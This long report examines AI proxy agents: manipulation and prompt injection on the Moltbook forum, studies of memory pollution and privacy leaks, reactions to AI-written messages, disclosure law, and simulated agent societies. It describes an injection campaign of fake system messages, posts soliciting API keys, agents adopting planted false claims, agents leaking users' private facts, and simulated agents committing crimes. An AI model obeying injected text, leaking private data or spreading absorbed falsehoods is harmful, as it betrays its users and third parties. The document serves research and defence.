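A proxy can act on a stranger's wishes even when its user has set sensible limits. A proxy on a forum reads strangers' text, holds private information about its user, and can send messages. This combination is dangerous because a stranger's post may lead the proxy to reveal the user's private details, perhaps while the user is asleep. A proxy that had no private information or couldn't send messages couldn't leak secrets this way.

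The weakness arises because a language model receives Ruth's instructions, her memory file and a stranger's comment all as text and has to determine which parts to follow. Moltbook makes this harder because its agents already fetch and follow instructions from a website every few hours.

### Four kinds of manipulation

| Method | What the stranger does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | writes text that the agent treats as an instruction | a post that looks like a system message tells agents to upvote it |
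| Ordinary persuasion | argues for a false or self-serving claim | a post gives plausible reasons to buy a bad bike |
| False social proof | makes a claim look popular, often with many accounts | ten accounts agree that the bike is excellent |
| Coaxing | asks questions or shares confidences to draw out private facts | an agent describes its user's illness and asks about Ruth's health |

Of the four methods, only prompt injection depends on the agent mistaking a stranger's text for an instruction. A filter that looks for suspicious commands could catch some prompt injection, but it would miss manipulation that contains no commands, such as ten friendly comments about a bike. People fall for the other three methods too, though they usually remember when they heard something from a stranger.

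### Spam and injected instructions on Moltbook

*When Agents Talk* used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and find out how much of this material the forum's agents might come across. Experts checked about 400 of the model's decisions, and a security specialist reviewed the posts it had marked as malicious.

| Category | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
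| Toxic, such as insults and harassment | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative, such as false authority and urgent demands | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious, such as scams and theft of login details | 3,378 | 1.48% |

The model marked 18.28% of posts as harmful, including a few hundred that it did not sort further. Most of the harmful posts were in the manipulative category, where the experts disagreed with the model most often. 10a Labs acknowledges that this category may include too much. The model could easily have marked a post as manipulative because an agent dramatically urged others to join its religion.

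The malicious posts were fewer but more serious. Some told agents to install add-ons from unknown sources or run commands on their users' computers. Others offered free access to an AI model through a stranger's server, which could have let the stranger read everything the agent sent. One agent wrote that its human was always sharing API keys (codes that give access to paid services), then asked other agents for theirs. Harmful posts often appeared in ordinary discussions about tools and automation, where an agent might look for advice.

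Two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, ran the largest campaigns, both on 31 January. The same person probably controlled both. The first campaign consisted of 5,295 posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma", 4,999 of them published in a single minute. The second consisted of 1,884 cheerful greetings containing a prompt injection that imitated a hidden system message and included fake commands to upvote posts and follow accounts. On the same day, Moltbook's exposed database would have let an attacker put similar text into posts by agents that others already trusted.

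If the model marked all 7,179 of these posts as harmful, one person was responsible for about 17% of the harmful posts on the forum. The second campaign also suggests that the 1.48% figure for malicious posts is too low. The largest group of similar posts in the malicious category contained only about 207 posts, so most of the campaign's 1,884 greetings must have ended up in another category. Counting them as malicious would raise the share to about 2.3%.

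These figures show what agents could have read. 10a Labs did not measure whether any agent obeyed an injected command, and someone can post the same command thousands of times without success.

### What an agent remembers from its feed

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to false claims that contain no instructions. By default, OpenClaw's heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's conversations, so posts the agent reads overnight can still be in the model's context when the user, who never saw them, asks for advice in the morning. If the model saves a claim to its memory file without recording the source, the claim later looks like something the agent knows.

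The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook to avoid misleading real users' agents. They set up five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, and wrote nine false posts. Three posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted the riskier of two invented financial services, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. Each agent read a post during a heartbeat, and the researchers then gave it a task on the same subject. They counted how often the agents relied on the false claim without mentioning the problem.

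In the first test, the task came in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the agents relied on the claim about 47% of the time. The rate was 61% for an agent with a bold personality and 17% for a sceptical one. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's status, and the agents relied on the claim much less often when at least one comment expressed doubt.

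Agreement is also much easier to fake than authority, especially on a site where one researcher registered a million agents. But the result is encouraging too, because an honest agent that publicly questions a claim may protect others that read the thread.

Letting the agents search the web barely helped, reducing the overall rate from 47% to 44%. Some agents did not search, and others searched but still trusted the post.

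Next, Zhang and colleagues tested whether false claims lasted. After the heartbeat, they gave the agents unrelated tasks and asked them, with varying firmness, to save their memories. Then they gave the agents the related task in a new session. The agents had read the false post either alone or as one of 20 in a growing feed. These results are for agents without web search.

| Request to save | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
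|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "jot down anything interesting from today" | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| "save what you've learned today to your notes" | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| "make sure everything important is saved to memory" | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Review the whole session and update MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The version with 20 posts is closer to ordinary use, and its rates are much lower. Each rate also seems to come from only 45 runs (five agents and nine posts), so 17.8% is eight runs and a difference of a few points means little. But even a low rate can add up, because agents visit a forum many times. In a hypothetical example, an agent that visits every four hours and picks up a lasting false belief on one visit in a hundred would gain about two such beliefs a month.

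Web search helped more here than in the first test, reducing the highest rate from 75.6% to 42.2% with one post and from 17.8% to 11.1% with 20 posts.

No agent saved a false claim unless someone asked it to save its memories. But OpenClaw itself prompts the model to save anything important before it condenses a long conversation, so an agent could save a false claim without its user ever asking it to remember anything.

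The study used a version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. A later update removes some of this text by deleting heartbeat turns that had nothing to report, but the heartbeat can still bring outside material into the user's session. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might be harder to fool. Still, the general result fits an analysis of the live forum Moltbook, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which social engineering worked much better than explicit prompt injection.

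### When does sharing a fact become a leak?

A proxy has to reveal some things about its user to be of any use, so a privacy test can't count every personal fact it mentions as a leak. Most researchers use contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared.

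Suppose Ruth's hospital appointment is for epilepsy. When the doctor's proxy asks which medicines she takes, her proxy should answer fully, because the doctor could otherwise prescribe something dangerous. A week later, the proxy of a man she is meeting for a first date asks why she would rather not drive. Her proxy can say that she prefers the train, but it shouldn't mention the epilepsy, because whether and when to tell him is up to her.

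Both conversations involve the same fact, but the recipient and purpose differ. A filter that blocked the word "epilepsy" would protect Ruth on the date but put her at risk with the doctor. The conditions on sharing also matter, since the doctor's proxy may pass her prescription to a pharmacy but not to her employer.

Tests often use a language model to decide what the privacy norms are. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5, which labelled each fact from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. A "leak" in the study is therefore a disclosure that a model predicted people would object to. Real users vary in what they object to, and some people with epilepsy, for example, tell others about it freely.

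### How often do agents leak?

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure leaks by agents that represent invented people. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) contains more than 300 scenarios, such as planning a hike for a woman who is having chemotherapy and has not told her friends. Sharma and colleagues gave each agent its own user's profile and had pairs of agents discuss tasks such as negotiating with a landlord. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated 25 days of activity by 2,533 agents on a forum like Moltbook. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents that work across a person's apps.

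| Study | Situation | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Jiang | agents for different users make plans | private facts that an agent stated or hinted at | 14% to 29%, depending on the model |
| Wang and Jiang | one user's own agents work together | private facts that an agent stated or hinted at | 40% to 67%, depending on the model |
| Sharma and colleagues | two agents talk for six turns | inappropriate facts that an agent stated in full | 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.7% for a Qwen3 model |
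| Priyanshu and colleagues | agents reply to one another on a forum | replies that revealed something private | 1.8% |
| *Capable but Careless* | an agent uses personal apps | scenarios with a leak | over half, for 12 of 15 agents |

The results differ so much partly because the studies count different things. Wang and Jiang chose a few private facts closely tied to each task, and counted hints as leaks. Sharma and colleagues counted every fact that would be inappropriate to share for the task, and their profiles averaged 147 facts. If 100 were inappropriate, a rate of 4.7% would still mean nearly five leaks in one conversation. *Capable but Careless* used three other agents to search for scenarios, so its final set may contain more traps than ordinary life does.

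Being helpful conflicts with being discreet. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the Qwen3 model passed on 45.6% of the facts that the tasks required, while Llama passed on only 24.5% but leaked about a sixth as much. Leaks rose up to threefold when conversations went from one turn to six. The models tested were fairly small and freely available, and none shared even half of what its task needed, so the best current models may balance helpfulness and discretion better.

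Priyanshu and colleagues argue that one leak makes another more likely. In their simulation, 12.8% of replies leaked something when the previous reply had leaked, compared with 1.6% when it had not. This is plausible because a model tends to continue a conversation in its existing style. An agent coaxing secrets out of another would exploit the same tendency.

But the subject of the conversation could explain much of the difference. More than 16% of posts in the community for introductions leaked something, compared with under 2% in communities about memory and tools. Suppose 5% of replies are in a community where 16% leak, the rest are in communities where 1% leak, and agents don't influence one another. A reply would still leak about 7.9% of the time after a leak and 1.6% of the time after a clean reply. Comparing replies within the same community would give a fairer estimate of contagion.

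Their figures are also an upper bound, as they acknowledge. The model that looked for leaks processed each post without the surrounding discussion, and it counted general identity details and employment as leaks, though many people would happily mention these in an introduction. On the real Moltbook, 34.6% of agents had disclosed something about their users, and most of those disclosures were similarly mild.

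### The inquiry into Meta's Muse

Private information can also leak without anyone tricking the agent. On 23 November 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation into Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in early September. Muse can manage email, keep a schedule and shop for its user. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* cites estimates that Muse has 11.2 million accounts. By comparison, about 185,000 agents have ever posted or commented on Moltbook.

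Knudsen was responding to reports that Muse compiles profiles of its users and may have revealed one user's details, including bank balances, to another, according to MadRobot's *Montana AG leads multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), which quotes the announcement. 96.7 KISS FM also mentions reports that Muse may read emails and texts without permission, build profiles of users' friends and family, and expose details through shared chat links.

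These are allegations, as Knudsen himself called them, and the announcement opened an inquiry without reporting any findings. His office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that attorneys general use before deciding whether to sue. The demand covers how Meta uses Muse users' data, how it checks ages, and whether it creates a profile "for every person in the user's life". Meta has 30 days to respond, until about 23 December. MadRobot notes that the announcement did not name the other states.

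If shared links did expose bank balances, a user may have shared a useful conversation without remembering that it also mentioned their savings. Making agents harder to manipulate would not prevent that, but a warning before sharing might.

The alleged profiles of friends and family raise a different problem because they concern third parties. Suppose Owen messages Ruth that he is looking for a new job, and her agent files this on a page about him. He told a friend, not a company's database, so by the standard of contextual integrity the filing may be a violation even if nobody else reads the page. Ruth gave her agent permission to read her messages, but that doesn't mean Owen would have agreed.

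### How well do the defences work?

The cheapest defence is to tell the agent to protect private information, and researchers have tested this more than any other.

| Test | Leaks without the instruction | Leaks with it | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Jiang, conversations between two parties | 36% | 32% | completed tasks fell from 81.8% to 79.5% |
| Wang and Jiang, larger groups | 11% | 13% | completed tasks rose from 86.6% to 88.1% |
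| Priyanshu and colleagues, GPT-4o | 2,624 posts | 2,102 posts | not reported |
| Priyanshu and colleagues, GPT-5 | 2,296 posts | 482 posts | not reported |
| *Capable but Careless*, three models | not comparable | 33 to 36 points lower | 16 to 23 points higher |

An instruction can therefore have a large effect or almost none. It reduced leaking posts by 79% with GPT-5 but only 20% with GPT-4o, so the effect depends heavily on the model. These percentages are based on the number of leaking posts, which would also fall if the instruction made an agent post less. The increase in usefulness in *Capable but Careless* is surprising. Perhaps agents that think about what a recipient should know also write more relevant messages.

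Wang and Jiang's instructions gave agents vague phrases to use in place of private facts, and full disclosures fell sharply. But some agents used the phrases to bring up subjects they would otherwise not have mentioned, such as by saying that a user "has some health considerations that affect meal choices". The researchers counted this as a partial leak. That scoring is debatable, since their own list of acceptable wording for the hike includes a very similar phrase. Still, a user who wants to keep an illness private would probably prefer that the agent not mention health at all.

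**Separating data from instructions** means preventing strangers' text from directing the agent. One way is to use two models. The first reads the feed but has no private data or tools, and can return only fixed details such as a price or a date. The second has the tools but never receives the original posts. An injected command would then be unlikely to reach the model that could carry it out. But Ruth's proxy could hardly hold a conversation this way, because a good reply depends on what the other person wrote.

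This separation would also do little against false social proof. The first model would pass "Twelve agents recommend this version" to the second as data, where it would look like any other fact. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording the source of every memory and running the heartbeat in a separate session, but they did not test either idea. A separate session would make the agent less convenient, since it might not have access in the morning to what it had read overnight. A sceptical personality reduced the success of false posts in their experiment, but they did not measure how often the sceptical agent rejected good advice.

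**Limiting what the agent knows** is more dependable against coaxing, because an agent can't reveal a fact it doesn't have. In one of Wang and Jiang's scenarios, a man with a heart condition allows his agent to say only that he has moderate fitness and prefers walking and swimming. If the agent that talks to other people's agents receives only that sentence, no question can draw out the diagnosis. But that agent can't explain why he should avoid sprint training, so it would have to ask him or another agent that knows.

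Dividing information among several agents does not by itself prevent leaks. The highest leak rates in Wang and Jiang's study came from a user's own agents, for instance when a health agent told a social agent more than it needed to plan a hike. Ordinary software has to enforce the boundary. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier design, AirGapAgent, that restricts the information a model receives for each task. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) has the agent plan who should receive which information before it acts.

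Even a well-chosen set of facts can give away a secret. The woman in the hiking scenario has treatment every other Tuesday and rests for the next two days. If her agent shares only her free days and her new preference for short, shady walks, a friend might still guess the rest. Wang and Jiang found that such indirect disclosure remained common even with their fullest instructions.

Limiting where an agent goes may also reduce leaks. In Priyanshu and colleagues' tests, average leak rates ranged only from 27.8% to 36.4% across ten profiles, but differed about eightfold across communities on the simulated forum. A user might prevent more leaks by keeping the agent out of the introductions community than by editing its profile.

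**Asking the user before disclosure** would leave the decision to the person who knows best, but none of these studies measured how well it works. It is also hard to decide when to ask. In Priyanshu and colleagues' simulation, about 22 in every 1,000 posts and replies leaked something, so asking before every post would mostly waste the user's time.

Suppose a checking program catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. Out of 1,000 posts, 22 of which are leaks, it would ask the user about roughly 18 leaks and 49 harmless posts, and miss four leaks. Many people would accept 67 questions instead of 1,000, but most of the questions would concern harmless posts, so prompt fatigue could still set in. Some questions about real leaks would also look harmless, because "May I tell Owen you're busy on Wednesday?" doesn't show what he already knows about the other Wednesdays.

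## Do people accept dealing with a proxy instead of a person?

Suppose Owen spends a Saturday repairing Ruth's bike, and that evening her proxy sends him a warm message of thanks. Owen may feel cheated if he learns that Ruth never saw the message, even though it revealed no secrets and cost nobody any money.

He may mind that he didn't know software had written to him. He may doubt that the message expresses what Ruth feels, since she could be annoyed about a scratch on the frame. Or he may accept that she is grateful and still be disappointed, because the thanks would have meant more if she had taken the trouble to write them.

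Each complaint has a different remedy. If the message had been labeled, Owen would have known that a proxy wrote it. Ruth could have read it before it was sent to make sure it matched her feelings. But she could have shown effort only by writing to him herself, and people usually use a proxy to avoid that effort.

### Most people do not suspect a machine

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people wrote messages with AI but sent them personally. A proxy does more than help write messages, so the results are only a rough guide to how people would treat one.

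An early experiment with Airbnb profiles, in 2019, suggested that merely suspecting a host of using AI could make readers trust that host less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) explains that this "Replicant Effect" appears when people believe they are reading a mix of AI-written and human-written texts.

More recent experiments suggest that people rarely suspect AI wrote a message unless something prompts them to. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a friend, a nanny's application, a job applicant's cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, but the researchers gave participants different information about who wrote them. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence. In this table, 0 is the average rating across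 the experiment.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how Alex wrote the email | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Alex or a chatbot could have written it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it all and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about the email's origin judged Alex as favourably as people who believed Alex had written it. Ratings fell slightly when people were unsure whether AI had written the email, and much more when they were sure it had.

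Zhu and Molnar also estimated how likely the uncertain group thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. They treated that group's rating as a mixture of the ratings for known human and known AI writing:

probability of AI = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

They consider the estimate of one in five naive, because 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because someone who edited one email with a chatbot in that time still wrote most of their own messages. One in five may even have been too high for emails that a chatbot wrote entirely. It would be much too low for a friend whose proxy sends every message.

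Experience with AI does not seem to make people more suspicious. Molnar reports in The Conversation on two experiments with more than 1,300 people in total, in which frequent users of AI also assumed that a person had written the messages. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a similar result from November 2026. Participants could barely tell which posts AI had altered, assumed a human author when unsure, and trusted the altered posts as much as the others.

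So a user could probably hide a proxy for quite a while. Experiments with imagined emails can't show how Owen would react if he discovered that Ruth's proxy had been writing to him for a year. He might start to doubt the messages Ruth wrote herself.

### What a label does to thanks and apologies

The damage from disclosing AI use depends on the kind of message. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to imagine getting a message from John, who organises neighbourhood events with them. Half saw a label stating that AI had helped write parts of the message. All the participants then rated how warm John seemed, from 1 to 7.

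| Message from John | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm when he thanked or apologised. The differences when he boasted or blamed were small and could be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat the message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like, whether that evidence is good or bad, rather than simply thinking worse of anyone who uses AI.

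An earlier study with 119 people measured this more directly. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. The researchers then calculated:

evidence of warmth = warm person's rating / (warm person's rating + cold person's rating)

Ratings of 9 and 3 give a result of 0.75. A result of 0.5 means the message gives no indication either way. The apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the label removed all of the apology's value as a sign of warmth. The message of blame rose from 0.39 without the label to 0.50 with it, but the change was not statistically significant.

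By this account, Ruth would lose a lot by having her proxy apologise to Owen and much less by having it complain to her landlord. She might even benefit from letting the proxy deliver unwelcome news, such as a last-minute dinner cancellation, because Owen would be slower to conclude that she is cold, though he might prefer to hear it from her.

Participants were fairly generous about John's reasons for using AI. Of the 145 explanations they gave, 73 were that he needed help finding the right words, 11 that he was lazy and 9 that he didn't care about the recipient. They might be less generous about someone using a proxy, which can send thanks before its user has thought of doing so.

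*From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who ask AI for relationship advice, shows that effort matters. Most participants thought that someone who consulted AI about how to talk to them was making an effort. One nearly cried when she learned that her mother had done so. A few disagreed, including one who called it "taking a shortcut". All the participants used AI this way themselves, so they may have been unusually sympathetic. The mother had also spent extra time on her daughter, whereas using a proxy would have saved her time.

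There is good evidence that disclosing AI use generally lowers trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure reduced trust, even among people who already suspected AI use. Findings about factual content are less consistent. The LinkedIn study cites a 2024 experiment in which an AI label had no significant effect on whether people believed the information. But in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) showed 547 people an email or social media post about remote work, and those who believed AI was involved were less willing to rely on it.

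### Do the words express the user's view?

Ruth could try to keep her proxy faithful by reading and correcting its messages. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for political opinions. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK each wrote paragraphs about three proposals. An AI model wrote another version of each paragraph from the person's input, and the person could edit that version until it reflected their opinion.

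The writers edited only 23% of the AI versions. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

To readers who didn't know about the AI, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry on scales from 0 to 100. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. But in a follow-up study, warning people about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI version.

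The comparison uses each writer's own paragraph as the standard, but some people may hold firmer views than they manage to express. Even so, user approval is weaker protection than it sounds, because Ruth could approve a message in good faith and still give Owen the wrong idea of how strongly she feels.

Röttger and colleagues also measured trust with real money. Readers received 20 pence per round and could give some of it to a paragraph's author, knowing that the researchers would triple the amount and the author could return a share. They gave 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. The difference was 2.49 pence for the paragraphs in which AI had most changed the impression of the writer. Hidden AI use can increase trust even though disclosed use reduces it, which gives users a reason not to disclose it.

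A more faithful model may also be less popular. The researchers built a system that chose versions closer to the writer's apparent position, and it cut the added extremeness by about half. But writers then preferred the AI text in 49% of cases, down from 59%, partly, it seems, because the new versions also made them look less confident and clear. A company that designs proxies to please users could easily make the proxies less accurate.

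### Practical and personal tasks

People are more willing to hand over some tasks than others. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults about 45 imagined tasks in nine areas of life (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, November 2026). Each person considered one task from each area and chose how much of it AI should do, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. Travel scored highest at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51, and 32% of the answers in that area were 0.

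The score for communication is weak evidence that people would happily let a proxy talk to their friends, because only one of the five communication tasks was drafting messages. The others were translation, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. Fewer than 60 people on average considered each task, so the survey can't reliably show whether they felt differently about messages.

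About 62% of the participants had a positive attitude towards AI, and more than half used language models at least daily. None tried an agent in the study, and people may change their minds after a proxy makes an embarrassing mistake.

Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people want AI to do much of the work but want to make the final decision themselves. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Participants explicitly asked for this control in only 8.8% of the written answers, though others may have taken it for granted.

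People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Participants in the earlier budget experiment were also more satisfied when they took part themselves than when a proxy represented them. But Wheeler and colleagues found, after adjusting for other factors, that people were no more reluctant to delegate tasks that affected the wellbeing of people they cared about. This is slightly worrying for third parties, since the survey covered using agents, not receiving messages from them.

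*Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how people responded to two AI doubles. The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky sends people who want advice to his, which has about 100 conversations a day. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his for student meetings, with less success. "They actually want to meet me," he said. People who write to a podcaster may mainly want an answer, and many would otherwise get none. A student who asks for a meeting may also hope the lecturer will remember them.

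Whether people accept a proxy can depend on the content of a message as well as the task. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, asked 169 people about imagined messages that revealed private information. Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. The messages came from either a person or that person's AI agent. When a message fully identified someone, recipients were less willing to accept it from an agent than from a person. One participant would have let a friend's agent tell a mutual friend about the participant's recent trauma, but only in general terms.

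### Company from agents that represent nobody

On Social.AI, a person posts and a crowd of AI followers replies. The app is a useful contrast because these followers are not proxies. In *When Nobody Around Is Real*, Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) analysed 883 public comments about the app, then asked 20 new users to use it for seven days and keep a diary.

Many of the public comments were about society at large. In 86 of them, people feared that bots would drown out human voices online, and in 72 they dismissed the company of AI followers as an illusion. The people who kept diaries were more concerned with the replies they got.

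| Reaction in the diaries | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Replies were too alike | 80 |
| Emotional connection was shallow | 41 |
| Felt supported | 24 |
| Replies were useful | 20 |
| Felt popular | 17 |
| Tired by the number of replies | 13 |
| Felt pressure to respond | 7 |

These figures count passages rather than people, so a few participants may account for many of them. One participant felt like a celebrity. On the fifth day, another wrote of feeling "lonelier than without using". A third disliked that the agents kept asking for news about her earlier posts.

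People would probably complain about similar replies from proxies too, because agents for different users also become alike. They could also get tired of the volume if all their friends had proxies that could write to them with almost no effort. The pressure to respond might be worse, since ignoring Ruth's proxy could offend Ruth. But proxies may feel less empty than Social.AI's followers, because a conversation with Ruth's proxy can lead to dinner with Ruth. These are guesses based on a small group, recruited through a US university, who used an app without any of their friends on it.

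### Should a proxy always identify itself?

The best argument for a universal disclosure rule is that people don't suspect AI by default, so they can't protect themselves. If Owen doesn't know he is talking to Ruth's proxy, he might mention trouble at work that he would tell Ruth but wouldn't want in the proxy's memory file. He might also take the proxy's "yes" as a firmer promise than it is, as could happen with a match on MoltMatch. The rule also stops users from making an exception for themselves whenever disclosure would be awkward.

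However, Sahebi and colleagues describe a "disclosure paradox", in which their participants thought it important to disclose AI use but penalised people who did. If disclosure is voluntary, honest users face a penalty that secretive ones avoid. Requiring everyone to disclose would be fairer, provided that people complied.

A rule requiring a notice on every message a proxy writes would cover many messages whose content doesn't depend on who wrote them. If Ruth's proxy tells a restaurant that four people are coming at seven, the restaurant only needs the number and the time. Notices on all such messages would soon become clutter. A strict rule could also embarrass people who use AI because they find writing difficult. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but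 inauthentic for close relationships.

A reasonable test is whether the recipient would act differently if they knew they were dealing with a proxy. The restaurant probably wouldn't, but Owen might, even when arranging a dinner, because he could choose not to explain why he is busy on Thursday.

Even a truthful label reveals little about how much the user contributed. Röttger and colleagues gave their models different amounts of material from the writer, then measured how much the AI version changed readers' impressions on 20 scales.

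| What the writer gave the model | Average change, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A number showing how far they agreed with the proposal | 10.5 |
| A few bullet points | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

All four could carry the same "AI-assisted" label, although some writers had supplied a whole argument and others a single number. A proxy writing from an old line in a memory file may have even less input from its user.

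A better notice would state whether Ruth had asked for the message and whether she had read it, though Owen would still have to trust her. Labels can also wrongly attribute a person's messages to an agent, as when people posed as agents on Moltbook. And a notice can't make up for the effort Ruth didn't put in, so if she wants Owen to know that she is grateful, she would do better to ring him.

### What the law requires

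Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act puts the main duty on the provider, usually the company or person that develops the system. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. As passed in 2024, the act applies this duty from 2 August 2026. The act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so the provider of a program like OpenClaw still has this duty even if the program is free.

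The article also requires "deployers", meaning those who use AI systems, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. But the act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. So if Ruth's proxy chats with Owen without identifying itself, its provider would probably be responsible. Responsibility is less clear if the provider had included a notice and Ruth told the proxy to leave it out. The provider's duty probably wouldn't apply if the software only drafted a message and Ruth sent it, since Owen would not be interacting directly with the AI.

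American state laws are narrower. California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence their vote. It defines a bot as an online account whose activity is all, or almost all, automated. The law could apply to a proxy that sold Ruth's desk by pretending to be her, if she intended the deception. But if she wrote many of the account's messages herself, the account might not count as a bot. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when a customer clearly asks. Neither state's law would cover Ruth's message of thanks to Owen, although Khadpe and colleagues found that knowing about AI use mattered most for thanks and apologies.

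## What do simulated societies of agents show, and how far can they be trusted?

In a simulation, researchers can restart the same agents from the same files, and they can change one thing, such as the model, to see what difference it makes. They can't rerun Moltbook's first week to find out whether Crustafarianism would appear again. A simulation also lets them read every agent's memory at any point without intruding on a real user.

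The method goes back to "Generative Agents", a 2023 project in which characters run by a language model lived in a small simulated town. Many later simulations also ran only once, which wastes the method's main advantage, that a simulation can be repeated. For example, 虎嗅网 describes five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI presented in May 2026, each with ten agents. The agents in the town run by Claude committed no crimes in 15 days and all survived, while those in the town run by Grok committed 183 crimes in about four days and all died. Some of that difference probably comes from the models. But the trouble in the Grok town began when one agent punched another, and with only one town per model, it is hard to tell how much of what followed resulted from that punch.

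### Fifty agents with no task

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated world ten times, for about 700 hours in total. It had 50 agents, all using the same Qwen model. Each had a fixed persona, a memory file that it wrote itself, and a timer that woke it after 30 minutes without activity. The agents could post on a public feed, send direct messages or talk in group workspaces, and they had no assigned goal. At intervals the researchers copied every agent and questioned the copies, so the questions couldn't affect the simulated world.

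In all ten runs, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled on a few. The researchers counted two agents as in contact during an hour if, for instance, one messaged, mentioned or read the other. They classed a pair as lasting after seven consecutive hours of contact. Pairs that had begun contact but not yet reached that point had a 56.5% chance of going quiet in the next hour, and quiet pairs rarely resumed. Lasting pairs had an 81.4% chance of continuing. The average agent ended up with 3.2 lasting partners, but because reading counts as contact, a partner may be more like a regular reader than a friend.

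More surprisingly, Alisch and colleagues claim that some of the same pairs formed in more than one run. A few repeats would happen anyway, because sociable agents have more partners in every run. The researchers therefore compared the results with shuffled networks, which kept each agent's number of partners but chose the partners at random.

| Runs in which a pair became lasting | Pairs observed | Pairs expected from shuffled networks |
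|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 544 | 549.1 |
| At least 2 | 174 | 188.8 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 2.2 |

More pairs lasted in four or more runs than would be likely by chance, but the excess is about 11 pairs out of 544. More than two-thirds of the pairs lasted in only one run. Watching a single run would have revealed a good deal about how many lasting pairs to expect, but very little about which agents would form them.

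Similar personalities hardly helped to predict which pairs would last. Given one pair that lasted and one that didn't, a statistical model that compared personas identified the lasting pair about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A model that used the emotions and traits the agents expressed when they first met was right 65% of the time. A model that used mainly how much they wrote to each other at that first meeting was right 75% of the time, and adding everything else raised this only to 76%. If people were like these agents, a service that matched them by comparing profiles would do poorly.

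### What altered the network

| World | Runs | Average lasting partners, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout as the model | 10 | 2.6 |
| Personas from either of two other collections | 5 each | about 5 |
| Personas based on people in Twin-2K-500 | 5 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5-Air as the model | 1 | 23 |
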